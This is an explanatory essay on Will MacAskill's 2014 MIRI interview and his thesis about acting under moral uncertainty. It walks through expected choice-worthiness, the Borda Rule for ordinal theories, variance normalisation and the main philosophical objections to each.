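# MIRI's 2014 interview with Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty

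## The interview, the thesis behind it and the question they address

Normative uncertainty means not knowing what one ought to do even when one knows all the relevant non-moral facts. Someone may know exactly how a pig lived and died and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat it. Will MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, wrote his Oxford doctoral thesis on how a person in that position should choose. On 8 April 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published a short written interview with him about the thesis.

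Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed MacAskill, who had just finished his doctorate and would start a research fellowship at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, that October. MacAskill had already co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Four of Muehlhauser's five questions concern one chapter of the thesis, in which MacAskill uses a voting method called the Borda Rule to choose among options when moral theories only rank them. Muehlhauser's last question is about the thesis's other main lessons, which MacAskill lists briefly.

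MIRI was then working on the mathematics of AI systems more capable than people. Its researchers studied how such a system should make decisions, how it could trust its own successors, and how anyone might give it goals worth having. The conversation with MacAskill was one of dozens of interviews MIRI published in 2013 and 2014 with outside experts in fields from computer security to philosophy. Neither man mentions AI or says why MIRI would care about the thesis. That link comes from later papers by MIRI and others.

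### The thesis and its central rule

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) opens with a choice about how to spend £20. MacAskill could buy a meal at an Indian restaurant or four bednets that would protect eight children against malaria. Even if he knew everything about what the money would do, he wouldn't know whether he must give it away, because he doesn't know how much he owes to distant strangers. This is normative uncertainty, as distinct from empirical uncertainty, which is doubt about the facts. Whether fish feel pain is an empirical question, but someone who knew that they do could still face the normative question of whether their pain counts morally. The thesis, dated February 2014, was supervised by Krister Bykvist and John Broome, two philosophers who had worked on related problems.

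In this argument, a credence is a degree of belief in a moral theory, between 0 and 1, and a person's credences across all the theories they consider add up to 1. Choice-worthiness is how strongly a given theory favours an option, all things considered. An ordinal theory only ranks options, so any numbers in the right order represent it equally well. A cardinal theory also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps in choice-worthiness between options, much as a temperature scale does for temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units, but a rise in temperature that is twice another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

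When every theory in play is cardinal, and the size of a gap on one can be set against the size of a gap on another, MacAskill says one should maximise expected choice-worthiness (MEC). The expected choice-worthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of A according to that theory. One works out the sum for each option and picks the highest. This is ordinary expected value with moral theories in the place of possible facts. Setting gaps on different theories against each other is called intertheoretic comparison, and philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense.

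The thesis's main example is a doctor called Susan. She has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness: Greg, who is human, and Harold and Harry, who are chimpanzees. She can cure Greg completely, cure both chimpanzees completely, or split the drug, which would bring Greg to 99% health and each chimpanzee to 50%. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. A complete cure is worth 100 if the patient's welfare counts. MacAskill scores her options as follows, and the last column applies his formula.

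| Option | Chimpanzees don't count (50%) | Chimpanzees count fully (50%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

The 199 is Greg's 99 plus 50 for each chimpanzee. The 0 in the top row is a slip. Curing Greg is worth 100 whether or not chimpanzees count, so both that entry and the option's expected value should be 100. Splitting still has easily the highest expected value. In *Moral Uncertainty*, the book that grew out of this work, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) rebuilt the case with one human, one chimpanzee and consistent numbers. Their expected values are 73.5 for splitting and 50 for either treating only the human or treating only the chimpanzee.

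The case is useful because splitting the drug is wrong on both of the views Susan takes seriously. If chimpanzees don't matter, she should have given Greg everything, since splitting is worth 99 rather than 100. If they do matter, she should have treated only them, since splitting is worth 199 rather than 200. She is certain that splitting is not the best option, yet it still looks like the only sane choice. Any rule that requires her to do what some theory regards as best therefore gets the case wrong.

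That refutes two simpler rules, and MacAskill has further objections to each. The first rule is to follow the theory one considers most probable. Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under this rule, they should kill the one. They then learn that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and they give each 30%. The theory that forbids the killing is now the most probable, so under the same rule they should not kill, though nothing relevant to the killing has changed.

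The other rule is to pick the option most likely to be permissible. MacAskill shows that it can lead a person in a circle. Someone whose credence is split about evenly among three theories may swap A for C, C for B, and B for a slightly worse copy of A, with two of the three theories favouring each swap. They end up with something that all three theories rank below the original A.

MacAskill's positive argument for MEC compares moral doubt with factual doubt. Someone might be sure that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but unsure whether chickens are persons. She might also be unable to tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make a creature a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. MacAskill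 finds that bizarre, and it is hard not to agree. He takes expected value as the standard way to handle factual doubt and applies it to moral doubt too. On his view, those who prefer a more risk-averse rule for facts can use the same rule for morals.

### Should moral doubt affect what one does?

Muehlhauser says in the interview that he expects many readers to find MEC intuitive. MacAskill objects that many philosophers, perhaps most, "get off the boat way before this point", because they deny that there is any sense of "ought" in which what one ought to do depends on one's moral uncertainty. He adds that he is glad not to have to defend his side, since he thinks the "no ought" position is "silly".

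The thesis is worded more politely, but it doesn't argue the point at length either. It offers two motivations, the first of which is an example. Jane is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so in decision-theoretic terms it dominates the foie gras. Surely there is some sense in which she ought to order the risotto, even if the foie gras is in fact harmless.

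The second motivation is that an "ought" should be able to guide action. In an earlier version of Susan's case, she has only Greg to treat and can't tell which of two diseases he has. Each of two drugs would cure one disease but kill him if he has the other; a third drug would nearly cure him in either case. "Give him whatever will cure him" is useless advice to her. She should give him the third drug, so there must be an "ought" that takes account of what she doesn't know. MacAskill argues that "do whatever the true moral theory requires" is useless in the same way to someone who doesn't know which theory is true.

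Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the parallel. He describes Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for a bottle that almost certainly holds sweetener but might hold arsenic. Using it would be wrong, even if it turns out to be sweetener. Martha, in contrast, has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the story, that it is permissible, though she still has some doubt. Weatherson says she is not reckless to order the steak. He admits that this view isn't particularly intuitive, and he gives several arguments for it.

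One argument targets the obvious principle behind the charge of recklessness: if one option might be wrong and the other certainly isn't, then choosing the first is wrong. Anyone who accepted this and had the slightest doubt about eating meat could deduce that eating it was wrong for them, which would turn their doubt into certainty. So nobody could accept the principle and remain merely unsure about meat, which is absurd. The argument is good, but it doesn't apply to MEC. MacAskill distinguishes the "ought" of moral theories from the "ought" of choosing under doubt (for which he uses the word "appropriate"), and his rule takes into account how wrong an option might be, not only whether it might be wrong.

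Weatherson's main argument concerns Martha's motive for turning down the steak. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so she could only be acting from a wish to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this moral fetishism. On this view, good people care about their friends, honesty and suffering, not about rightness in the abstract. Weatherson also gives the example of Bob, who doesn't enjoy visual art but thinks it possible, though unlikely, that appreciating beauty is in itself part of a good life. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake in skipping the gallery on his way home.

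MacAskill had already answered the Bob case in the thesis. He points out that an hour of boredom is bad for Bob, so going home may well be the right choice under MEC. If Bob instead has two equally long routes and one passes great architecture, MacAskill thinks Bob should take that one. That seems right, though someone who shares Weatherson's intuition will probably be unmoved.

Weatherson also has a reply to the demand for guidance, which is harder to dismiss. In his example, a woman has 50%, 10% and 40% credence in three moral theories. Given these credences, her three options have a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of being permissible, but their expected values are −8, −7 and −1, which reverses the ranking. (Weatherson prints −2 for the last, but his own figures give −1, and the order is the same.) She doesn't know whether to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the first,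 or the one with the highest expected value, which is the last. She decides to avoid whatever comes last under either rule, and so takes the middle option, which is best under neither. Her uncertainty about morality has led to uncertainty about how to handle it, and the same problem can recur at further levels. Weatherson concludes that every theory at some point holds people to a standard they may sincerely reject, so it may as well be the standard of what actually matters.

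Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, uses a claim about blame to argue that what people should do does not depend on their moral credences. She claims that people are blameworthy for an action only if, given their state of mind, they should not have done it. For example, a woman who gives her husband poison, with every reason to think it is his medicine, is not to blame for poisoning him. Harman then describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and kills innocent people to protect its finances, sincerely certain that loyalty requires it. If what people should do depended on their moral credences, Max would have done what he should have done and would be blameless. But Harman considers him a paradigm of someone to blame. She concludes that what people should do depends on their beliefs about the facts, together with whatever moral theory is true. She grants that the claim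 about blame is controversial.

Harman's case of partial doubt is more awkward for MEC. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to speakers who say that women should not drive, he gives 10% credence to the view that teaching her would be a grave wrong. If breaking his promise counts as a wrong of size 1, MEC implies that he should break it if teaching her would be more than nine times as bad on the speakers' view, since 10% of anything above 9 exceeds 90% of 1. Harman says he should teach her, and that she would be right to resent him if he didn't.

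Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher who had defended hedging between moral theories since 2009, answered both critics in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016). He says that Martha can be motivated by concern for the cow. If she has some credence that its interests matter, she can care about them to some degree, just as people drive to a shop they only suspect is open. Even if her motive were bad, that would not make the rule she follows false. He also argues that someone who knows she is unsure and acts without weighing the possibilities is taking a leap of faith, which is not obviously more admirable than weighing them.

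In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) argues against Harman by defending an "ought" that refers to a person's best try at doing what there is reason to do. "Follow the true theory" can't describe anyone's best try, because it doesn't help a person who is unsure which theory is true. Sepielli also thinks Weatherson's regress will often end. People who are unsure which rules to follow may still find that, at some level of the regress, most of the rules they find credible favour the same action. He hopes people's actual deliberation will go this way, but he doesn't guarantee it.

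Sepielli answers the case of the father by conceding some ground. On his version, a moral claim is weighted by how probable it really is, not by how probable the father finds it, so the claim about women and driving gets roughly zero. This saves Sepielli's view but not MacAskill's, because the credences in the MEC formula are the decision-maker's own. MacAskill's best defence is probably a remark in one of his footnotes. Most defenders of such rules mean them as rules of rationality, while Weatherson and Harman read them as moral rules, so the two sides seem to be arguing about different claims. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord later developed the rational reading, on which even a person with terrible values can act more or less sensibly in light of them. On this reading, MEC implies only that the father's refusal would fit his beliefs. It doesn't excuse him, and his daughter can go on resenting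 him. But "ought" then means a good deal less than it did in the example of Susan and the vial.

The critics' view faces an objection from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski, who argues that ignoring people's moral beliefs can mean recommending an act they are certain is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024), which MacAskill co-wrote, reports the argument. The problem can arise when moral and factual beliefs are linked. Suppose someone is sure that either theory 1 is true and a coin landed heads, or theory 2 is true and it landed tails, with a 50% chance of each. In both cases option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, so they are certain A is better. Theory 1, which happens to be true, also implies that if the coin landed tails, B would be worth 10 and A would be worth 0. An adviser who keeps the 50% chance of tails but ignores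 the person's moral beliefs and applies theory 1 will value A at 0.5 and B at 5, and will recommend B.

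## Ranking options by a vote among moral theories

MEC multiplies choice-worthiness by credence, so it needs a number from every theory, but some theories only rank options. MacAskill's example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. He doesn't think it makes sense to ask which of those two gaps is larger. Any numbers chosen to fit the ranking would settle the choice arbitrarily. Suppose someone has 40% credence in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B, and 60% in a cardinal theory on which B is better by 10. If the ordinal gap is set at 1, B wins by 6 to 0.4, but if it is set at 100, A wins by 40 to 6.

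Cardinal theories usually derive the differences in value between options from how they rank gambles. If a utilitarian theory ranks saving one person for certain as equal to a 50% chance of saving two others, then going from nobody saved to one is as big a step as going from one to two. This method fails for theories that base an act's rightness on its actual results or on the agent's intentions, since these may not rank gambles at all. Other theories follow common sense so closely that they break the consistency rules the method relies on.

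Some philosophers had concluded from problems like this that hedging between moral theories was hopeless. Derek Parfit called the difficulty of comparing theories "fatal", and Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that one should follow the theory most likely to be right. MacAskill argues that the rule for choosing should depend on how much information the theories provide. When they only rank the options, he treats the choice as an election in which the theories are the voters, with each vote weighted by the decision-maker's credence in that theory.

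### The Borda Rule

The voting rule MacAskill recommends is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options that the theory ranks below it. Its credence-weighted score is the sum of its Borda scores across all the theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. The option with the highest credence-weighted score wins.

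In MacAskill's example, someone has 80% credence in Kantianism, which ranks three options in the order A, B, C. They have 20% credence in Contractualism (roughly, the view that right acts follow principles nobody could reasonably reject), which ranks them C, B, A.

| Option | Score on Kantianism (80%) | Score on Contractualism (20%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
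| C | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

Here the most probable theory also ranks the winner first, so the vote doesn't change the choice. It does in a case from the thesis. Julia, a judge, is confident that a murder defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, call for a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options in that order, 34% in a common-sense view that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31% in a duty-based theory that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Following the most probable theory means convicting an innocent man, which the other two theories rank last. The Borda Rule gives 1.34 for a retrial, 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction. No theory ranks the retrial below second, which seems a good enough reason to choose it.

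### Updating Consistency

Many voting rules would give Julia the same answer. MacAskill prefers Borda's rule mainly because it satisfies a condition he calls Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory ranks A above B, and A is already the more appropriate choice. If the person's credence in that theory rises, and their other credences shrink in proportion, A must remain more appropriate than B.

It is easy to see why the Borda Rule satisfies this. Raising the credence in a theory T amounts to multiplying all the old credences by some fraction k and giving the remaining 1 − k to T. So

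new lead of A over B = k × (old lead) + (1 − k) × (lead on T alone)

and since both leads on the right are positive, A stays ahead. In the Kantian example, A leads B by 0.6. If credence in Kantianism rises from 80% to 90%, k is 0.5 and the lead becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

Voting theorists tend to most admire Condorcet extensions, rules that compare options in pairs and choose the option that beats every other, if there is one. They differ in what they do when there isn't. The Simpson–Kramer method, MacAskill's example, chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. He tests it on the case of a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb a munitions factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or go in heavily armed (D). She has some credence in each of five theories, then hears new arguments for the last of them.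 The later credences below come from *Moral Uncertainty*, which corrects the thesis's figure for utilitarianism.

| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
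| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the credences change, the worst defeats of A, B, C and D are by margins of 6/16, 6/16, 8/16 and 4/16, and D wins with the smallest. Afterwards the margins are 10/20, 2/20, 4/20 and 8/20, so B wins, even though the only theory that gained credence ranks D above B. Under the Borda Rule, the winner changes from A, which that theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

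The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet extension has a fault of this kind. MacAskill (2010) had argued that, for one class of cases, all satisfactory procedures were Condorcet extensions, so this argument marks a change of mind.

The Borda Rule isn't the only rule that satisfies Updating Consistency. Choosing the option most likely to be best does too, though it ignores everything below first place. MacAskill adds a condition called Cancellation, which says that if, for every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one, then all the options are equally appropriate. Susan, in the vial case, gives 50% credence to each of two views that rank the options in opposite orders. If those views were merely ordinal, the three options would tie under the Borda Rule, and splitting the drug would lose its advantage. MacAskill accepts this kind of result because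 he thinks someone who is neutral about risk when using MEC should be neutral here too. But the case for splitting the drug depended on the sizes of the gaps between options, which rankings don't include.

### Splitting an option

The Borda Rule's result also depends on how one counts the options. Suppose a theory with 70% credence ranks A, B, C, and a theory with 30% ranks B, C, A. A scores 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and B scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, so A wins. Now suppose C is taking the bus, and two identical buses are waiting. If each bus counts as a separate option, A scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and B scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, so B wins, even though nobody has learned anything relevant to choosing between A and B.

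MacAskill says this objection would be devastating if it had no answer. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered it by suggesting that each option be given a measure, the share of the space of possibilities that it takes up. Drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of that space than drinking tea with one's left hand at 3pm tomorrow. An option's score on a theory is the total measure of the options that the theory ranks below it. (The thesis also subtracts the measure of the options above it, which handles ties better and doesn't change the winners here.) If A, B and C have a third each, A scores 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.467 and B scores 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.433. Two buses with a sixth each have the same combined measure as one with a third, so the scores stay the same and A still wins. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, since their measures can still add up to 1.

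The difficulty then is deciding how large each option is. MacAskill mentions several ways to measure this, including the range of positions and velocities that particles could have, the length of the shortest description of a possible world, and the probabilities one would assign before seeing any evidence. He doesn't choose among them and thinks an intuitive sense of size is enough in practice.

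Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that any natural measure will work, because the rule's verdicts would depend implausibly on irrelevant facts about the situation. The bus example supports his objection. If A and B are equally large, A wins only while C takes up less than 40% of the possibilities. At 50%, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.575. If size depends on where people's bodies could end up, redescribing the options won't change which of A and B someone ought to choose, but a morally irrelevant fact could, such as the length of a bus route they have no intention of taking.

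The economist Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also finds the ordinary Borda rule far too sensitive to near-copies of an option, and to options that everyone ranks below another option. As a repair, he proposes weighting the options by a formula that depends on the voters' rankings. For moral theories, that would at least avoid having to measure the space of possibilities.

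### Arrow's theorem and the missing option

Treating theories as voters also makes Arrow's theorem relevant. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can have every property one would reasonably want. The version MacAskill prefers uses four properties. The rule must work for any set of rankings, and it must rank one option above another whenever all the theories do. No single theory may dictate the result whatever the others favour. Finally, under Contraction Consistency, removing options that were not among the most appropriate must leave the most appropriate ones unchanged.

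MacAskill regards the other properties as essential, so he gives up Contraction Consistency. Suppose the credences in the bus example were 60% and 40%, with the same rankings. A scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so B wins. If the bus is cancelled, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so A wins. Using a measure doesn't prevent this, because an option has disappeared altogether. MacAskill compares this to a diner who prefers blueberry ice cream to strawberry but switches to strawberry on hearing that there is also chocolate. Such a person might have reason to pay to find out whether an option is available even when they know they won't take it.

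Part of his defence is that every voting rule with the other properties has the same defect. He also argues that some violations are reasonable. His example is an employer choosing among three applicants, who has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%. Whoever the employer hires, most of his credence favours another applicant over that one, so it seems fair to follow the ranking with the most credence and hire C. If A withdraws, the employer should hire B, who beats C.

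That is a decent defence of hiring C, but it doesn't cover the 60/40 case. There, A beats both B and the bus by 60% to 40%, so there is no deadlock. B wins only because the less probable theory ranks the bus between B and A, and the Borda Rule treats that extra place as if it doubled how much worse A is than B.

One could avoid the dependence on the menu by scoring each option against every possible option, available or not. MacAskill calls this the Broad version of the rule; the Narrow version counts only available options. The Broad version satisfies Contraction Consistency but produces stranger results. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that ranks A above B, and 1% in a theory that ranks B above A. A looks like the obvious choice. But if A and B are one place apart on the first theory and 200 places apart on the second, the weights are 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for A and 0.01 × 200 =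 2 for B, so B wins. MacAskill told Muehlhauser that this seemed wrong, as if one were "faking" cardinality. The Broad version is also close to unusable, because nobody knows how an option ranks among all possible options. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively choose the Narrow version, while allowing that a reasonable person could choose the Broad one.

### Tarsney's alternative and the later debate

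Tarsney's other objection is that the Borda Rule treats ordinal theories as if they were cardinal, and the Narrow version seems to do the same. An ordinal theory doesn't imply that a difference of two places matters twice as much as a difference of one, but the rule counts it that way. *Moral Uncertainty* states that the scores don't represent choice-worthiness and are only a way of reaching a decision. That probably won't satisfy anyone who shares Tarsney's worry, since the decision still depends on the spacing between scores. Nehring's *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023) similarly describes the Borda approach as using rank to impute strength of preference. He thinks Condorcet's approach is more reliable but may throw away too much information.

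Tarsney chooses a Condorcet method, the McKelvey uncovered set. One option covers another if it wins their head-to-head contest, beats everything the other beats, and loses only to options that also beat the other. The person may choose any option that nothing covers. In the 70/30 and 60/40 cases, A covers everything else, so it is the only permitted choice however many buses there are, and no measure is needed to get this result.

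Tarsney says that his method mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet extensions, and it does fairly well in the commander's case. At first the uncovered options are A, B and D. After she gains credence in the last theory, they are A, C and D, so C, that theory's favourite, has replaced B, its third choice. But the method permits three of her four options both times, and it lets the employer hire any of his three applicants. It avoids the questionable precision of Borda scores, but in the hardest cases it also gives much less guidance.

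MacAskill published the argument of his thesis chapter in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 2016, and *Moral Uncertainty* reuses most of that article. The book also deals with people who have credence in both ordinal and cardinal theories. In 2010 MacAskill favoured working in stages, starting with the theories that provide the most information, but this can violate Updating Consistency. Suppose someone has 4/9 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks A, B, C, 2/9 in a cardinal theory that values the options at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in another, comparable cardinal theory that values them at 0, 10 and 20. Averaging the cardinal theories puts C first, and their combined vote of 5/9 defeats the ordinal theory, so C wins. If the person then loses all credence in the theory with values 20, 10 and 0, the ordinal theory has 4/7 of the vote and A wins. This violates Updating Consistency because A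 became the winner when the person lost credence in a theory that ranks A first.

The three authors therefore "very tentatively" recommend a single-step procedure that puts Borda scores and cardinal values on a common scale by equalising their variance, then averages them all. They acknowledge that this is in effect an extension of MEC. Tarsney pointed out to them privately that the single-step procedure can also violate Updating Consistency when a person is unsure about the facts as well. They reply that one should average over each combination of theory and facts separately. This imposes expected value even on moral theories that reject it, which they are willing to accept.

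Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?* (2021), defends working in stages as the least bad approach. He points out that theories differ in many more ways than being ordinal or cardinal. An extreme libertarian theory might only sort acts into permissible and impermissible, while other theories have infinite values or several dimensions of value. A single formula probably couldn't represent all of them adequately. Both approaches can violate Updating Consistency, the condition that originally favoured Borda, so it doesn't clearly decide between them.

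PhilArchive lists several newer responses to the *Mind* article. Jennifer Carr argued in 2022 that ordinal theories are a harder problem for MEC than comparisons between cardinal ones. Johan Gustafsson raised a separate objection that year about sequences of choices. In 2023 Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examined a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others to treat theories as delegates in a parliament, who bargain as well as vote. Joe Horton and Jacob Ross proposed in 2025 that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility on some permissible set of preferences. They designed their view partly for people with credence in theories whose evaluations are indeterminate, a case they think the dominant approaches can't handle.

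## The interview's closing claims and how they have fared

MacAskill answered Muehlhauser's last question with six short claims and almost no argument. The first was that MEC is the best approach to moral uncertainty and can answer the objections to it. The others concerned how to compare theories, decision theory, the value of studying ethics, and human extinction. He attached a warning only to the claim about extinction.

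### Why theories are hard to compare

MEC needs the numbers from different theories to be in a common unit, but a cardinal theory doesn't supply one. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten wouldn't change the theory, but it would make the theory's influence on the average ten times as large.

One remedy is to find a difference in value on which two theories agree and use it as the common unit. MacAskill shows how this fails for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, and a drug would give each of two 16-year-olds nine more years. On both theories, saving two is twice as good as saving one, so one might treat saving one as equally valuable on each. Its value is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian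 units. But if the patients are 64, the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. The exchange rate therefore depends on the age of the patients used to set it.

Average and total utilitarianism are no easier to compare. Let A be a world of N people with wellbeing 100, B a world of 10N people with wellbeing 99, and C a world of 1,000N people with wellbeing 1. B is within 1% of the best option on both theories, so it looks like the sensible hedge whatever N is. But at equal credence, B comes out best only if a unit of average wellbeing is worth between about 0.1N and 890N units of total wellbeing. That rate must be below 890 if N is 1 and above 1,020 if N is 10,000, so no fixed rate makes B the best choice for every N. (The thesis makes an arithmetic error here, and the populations it uses, 1 and 1,000, don't conflict.)

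### Fanaticism

Even if theories can be compared, a theory with very little credence may determine what someone should do because its stakes are so high. MacAskill's example is Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is almost certain of utilitarianism, which says lying is better by 9.9, but he has a tiny credence in an absolutist theory that says lying is infinitely wrong. Any positive credence times minus infinity is minus infinity, so MEC forbids the lie.

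Very large finite numbers cause the same problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a bacterium has a billionth of a human's value. There are about 10³¹ bacteria, so their expected value equals that of 10¹³ humans, over a thousand times the number alive. Saving bacteria might then be the most important moral goal, a conclusion MacAskill calls ridiculous.

His main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. Anyone with some credence in an infinitely good heaven, open only to churchgoers, would have to go to church. He admits that no wholly satisfactory solution exists, but says that whatever works for factual uncertainty will work for moral uncertainty. This preserves his analogy between the two, but it doesn't tell Doug what to do. In real life, Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both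 options then have an expected value of minus infinity, so MEC can't rank them.

MacAskill's second reply replaces infinity with a pair of numbers, in which the first always takes priority. Under absolutism, lying scores (−0.1, 10), because the small wrong of lying outranks the ten lives it saves. If the two theories agree about the value of lives, utilitarianism's 9.9 is the second number, and Doug should not lie, however low his credence in absolutism. If they agree instead about how bad a lie is, the 9.9 is the first number. MacAskill gives Doug 98.5% credence in utilitarianism with the first comparison, 0.5% in utilitarianism with the second, and 1% in absolutism. Weighted by credence, the first numbers add up to 0.005 × 9.9 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0485, which is positive, so Doug should lie.

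That is the right answer, but it depends on the 0.5%, and the 98.5% has no influence. MacAskill (2019) raised a similar worry himself in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, where he wrote that someone who follows a comparison with very high stakes and very low credence may be entering "fanaticism" territory.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls the finite version of the problem "swamping". He points out that it comes from the feature that makes MEC attractive, its sensitivity to how much is at stake. He proposes replacing the value each theory assigns to an option with how much the person would want that option if the theory were true. This puts every theory on one scale, and most people's desires presumably don't grow without limit. But the advice then depends on how much the person cares about morality, which won't satisfy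 anyone who thinks the question is a moral one.

### Giving theories an equal say

MacAskill recommends variance normalisation to people who think theories can't be compared. This method divides the values each theory assigns to options by their standard deviation, which gives all the theories the same spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean.

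| Option | T1 (60%) | T2 (40%) | Expected value, raw numbers | Expected value, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 1.47 |
| B | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.89 |
| C | 5 | 900 | 363 | 1.54 |

B wins on the raw numbers because T2's are so large. C wins once each theory's numbers are divided by their standard deviation, which is about 4.08 for T1 and 450 for T2. C is a natural compromise because it is halfway up the scale on T1 and nearly the best option on T2. Multiplying every T2 number by a million would not change the last column. The Borda Rule would choose A, so each of the three methods leads to a different option.

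The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 to equalise the distance between each theory's best and worst options. MacAskill objects that this gives too much weight to theories that sort nearly everything into two groups. He compares an absolutist theory with a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If their ranges are equal, lying is as bad under absolutism as that outcome is under utilitarianism. Someone with 1% credence in absolutism then shouldn't lie even to a murderer at the door. Equalising variance instead gives the absolutist theory less weight, because so many of its options are at the extremes.

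MacAskill also offers two formal arguments for giving theories equal variance. The first treats the scores a theory gives its options as the coordinates of a point, and measures how far that point lies from a theory on which all options are equal. Making this distance the same for every theory gives them equal variance. MacAskill concedes that another reasonable measure would favour a different rule, based on the average distance from the median. The second argument uses Owen Cotton-Barratt's proof that only equal variance gives every theory the same expected benefit from having a vote, before anyone knows which choices will come up.

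### Intuitive comparisons and amplified theories

Variance normalisation is only MacAskill's fallback. In the interview he says that the arguments against comparing theories don't work and that people should feel comfortable using their intuitions. He is more cautious in his thesis, where he uses the prioritarian and average-utilitarian cases to argue that some theories seem incomparable. He recommends putting most of one's credence in comparability and using variance normalisation for the rest.

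MacAskill's case for intuition starts from the ordinary remark that if the philosopher Peter Singer is right, our duties to the global poor are much stronger than we had thought. This remark compares two moral views, and it seems both meaningful and true. Singer argues that failing to give to the very poor is as bad as walking past a drowning child. To estimate the stakes, MacAskill asks when someone would have to pay $3,400, then roughly the cost of saving a life through charity, to improve a drowning child's chances. A one in ten chance of rescue seems enough, so keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong. At one in a hundred, the intuition becomes shaky. MacAskill concludes that someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view ought to give, while someone with less than 1% may perhaps keep the money. The method gives no clear answer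 between those figures, and such intuitions probably can't be made more precise.

Equal variance also gives the wrong result in some easy cases. Suppose one utilitarian theory counts only humans, and another counts all sentient creatures. The natural comparison is that humans matter equally on both, and the world contains more value on the second. Equalising the variance makes each human matter less on the second theory. MacAskill also imagines a man who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, and finally of his own happiness. He seems to be approaching nihilism gradually, but if his views must have equal variance, whatever he still values has to matter more at each step, until suddenly nothing matters.

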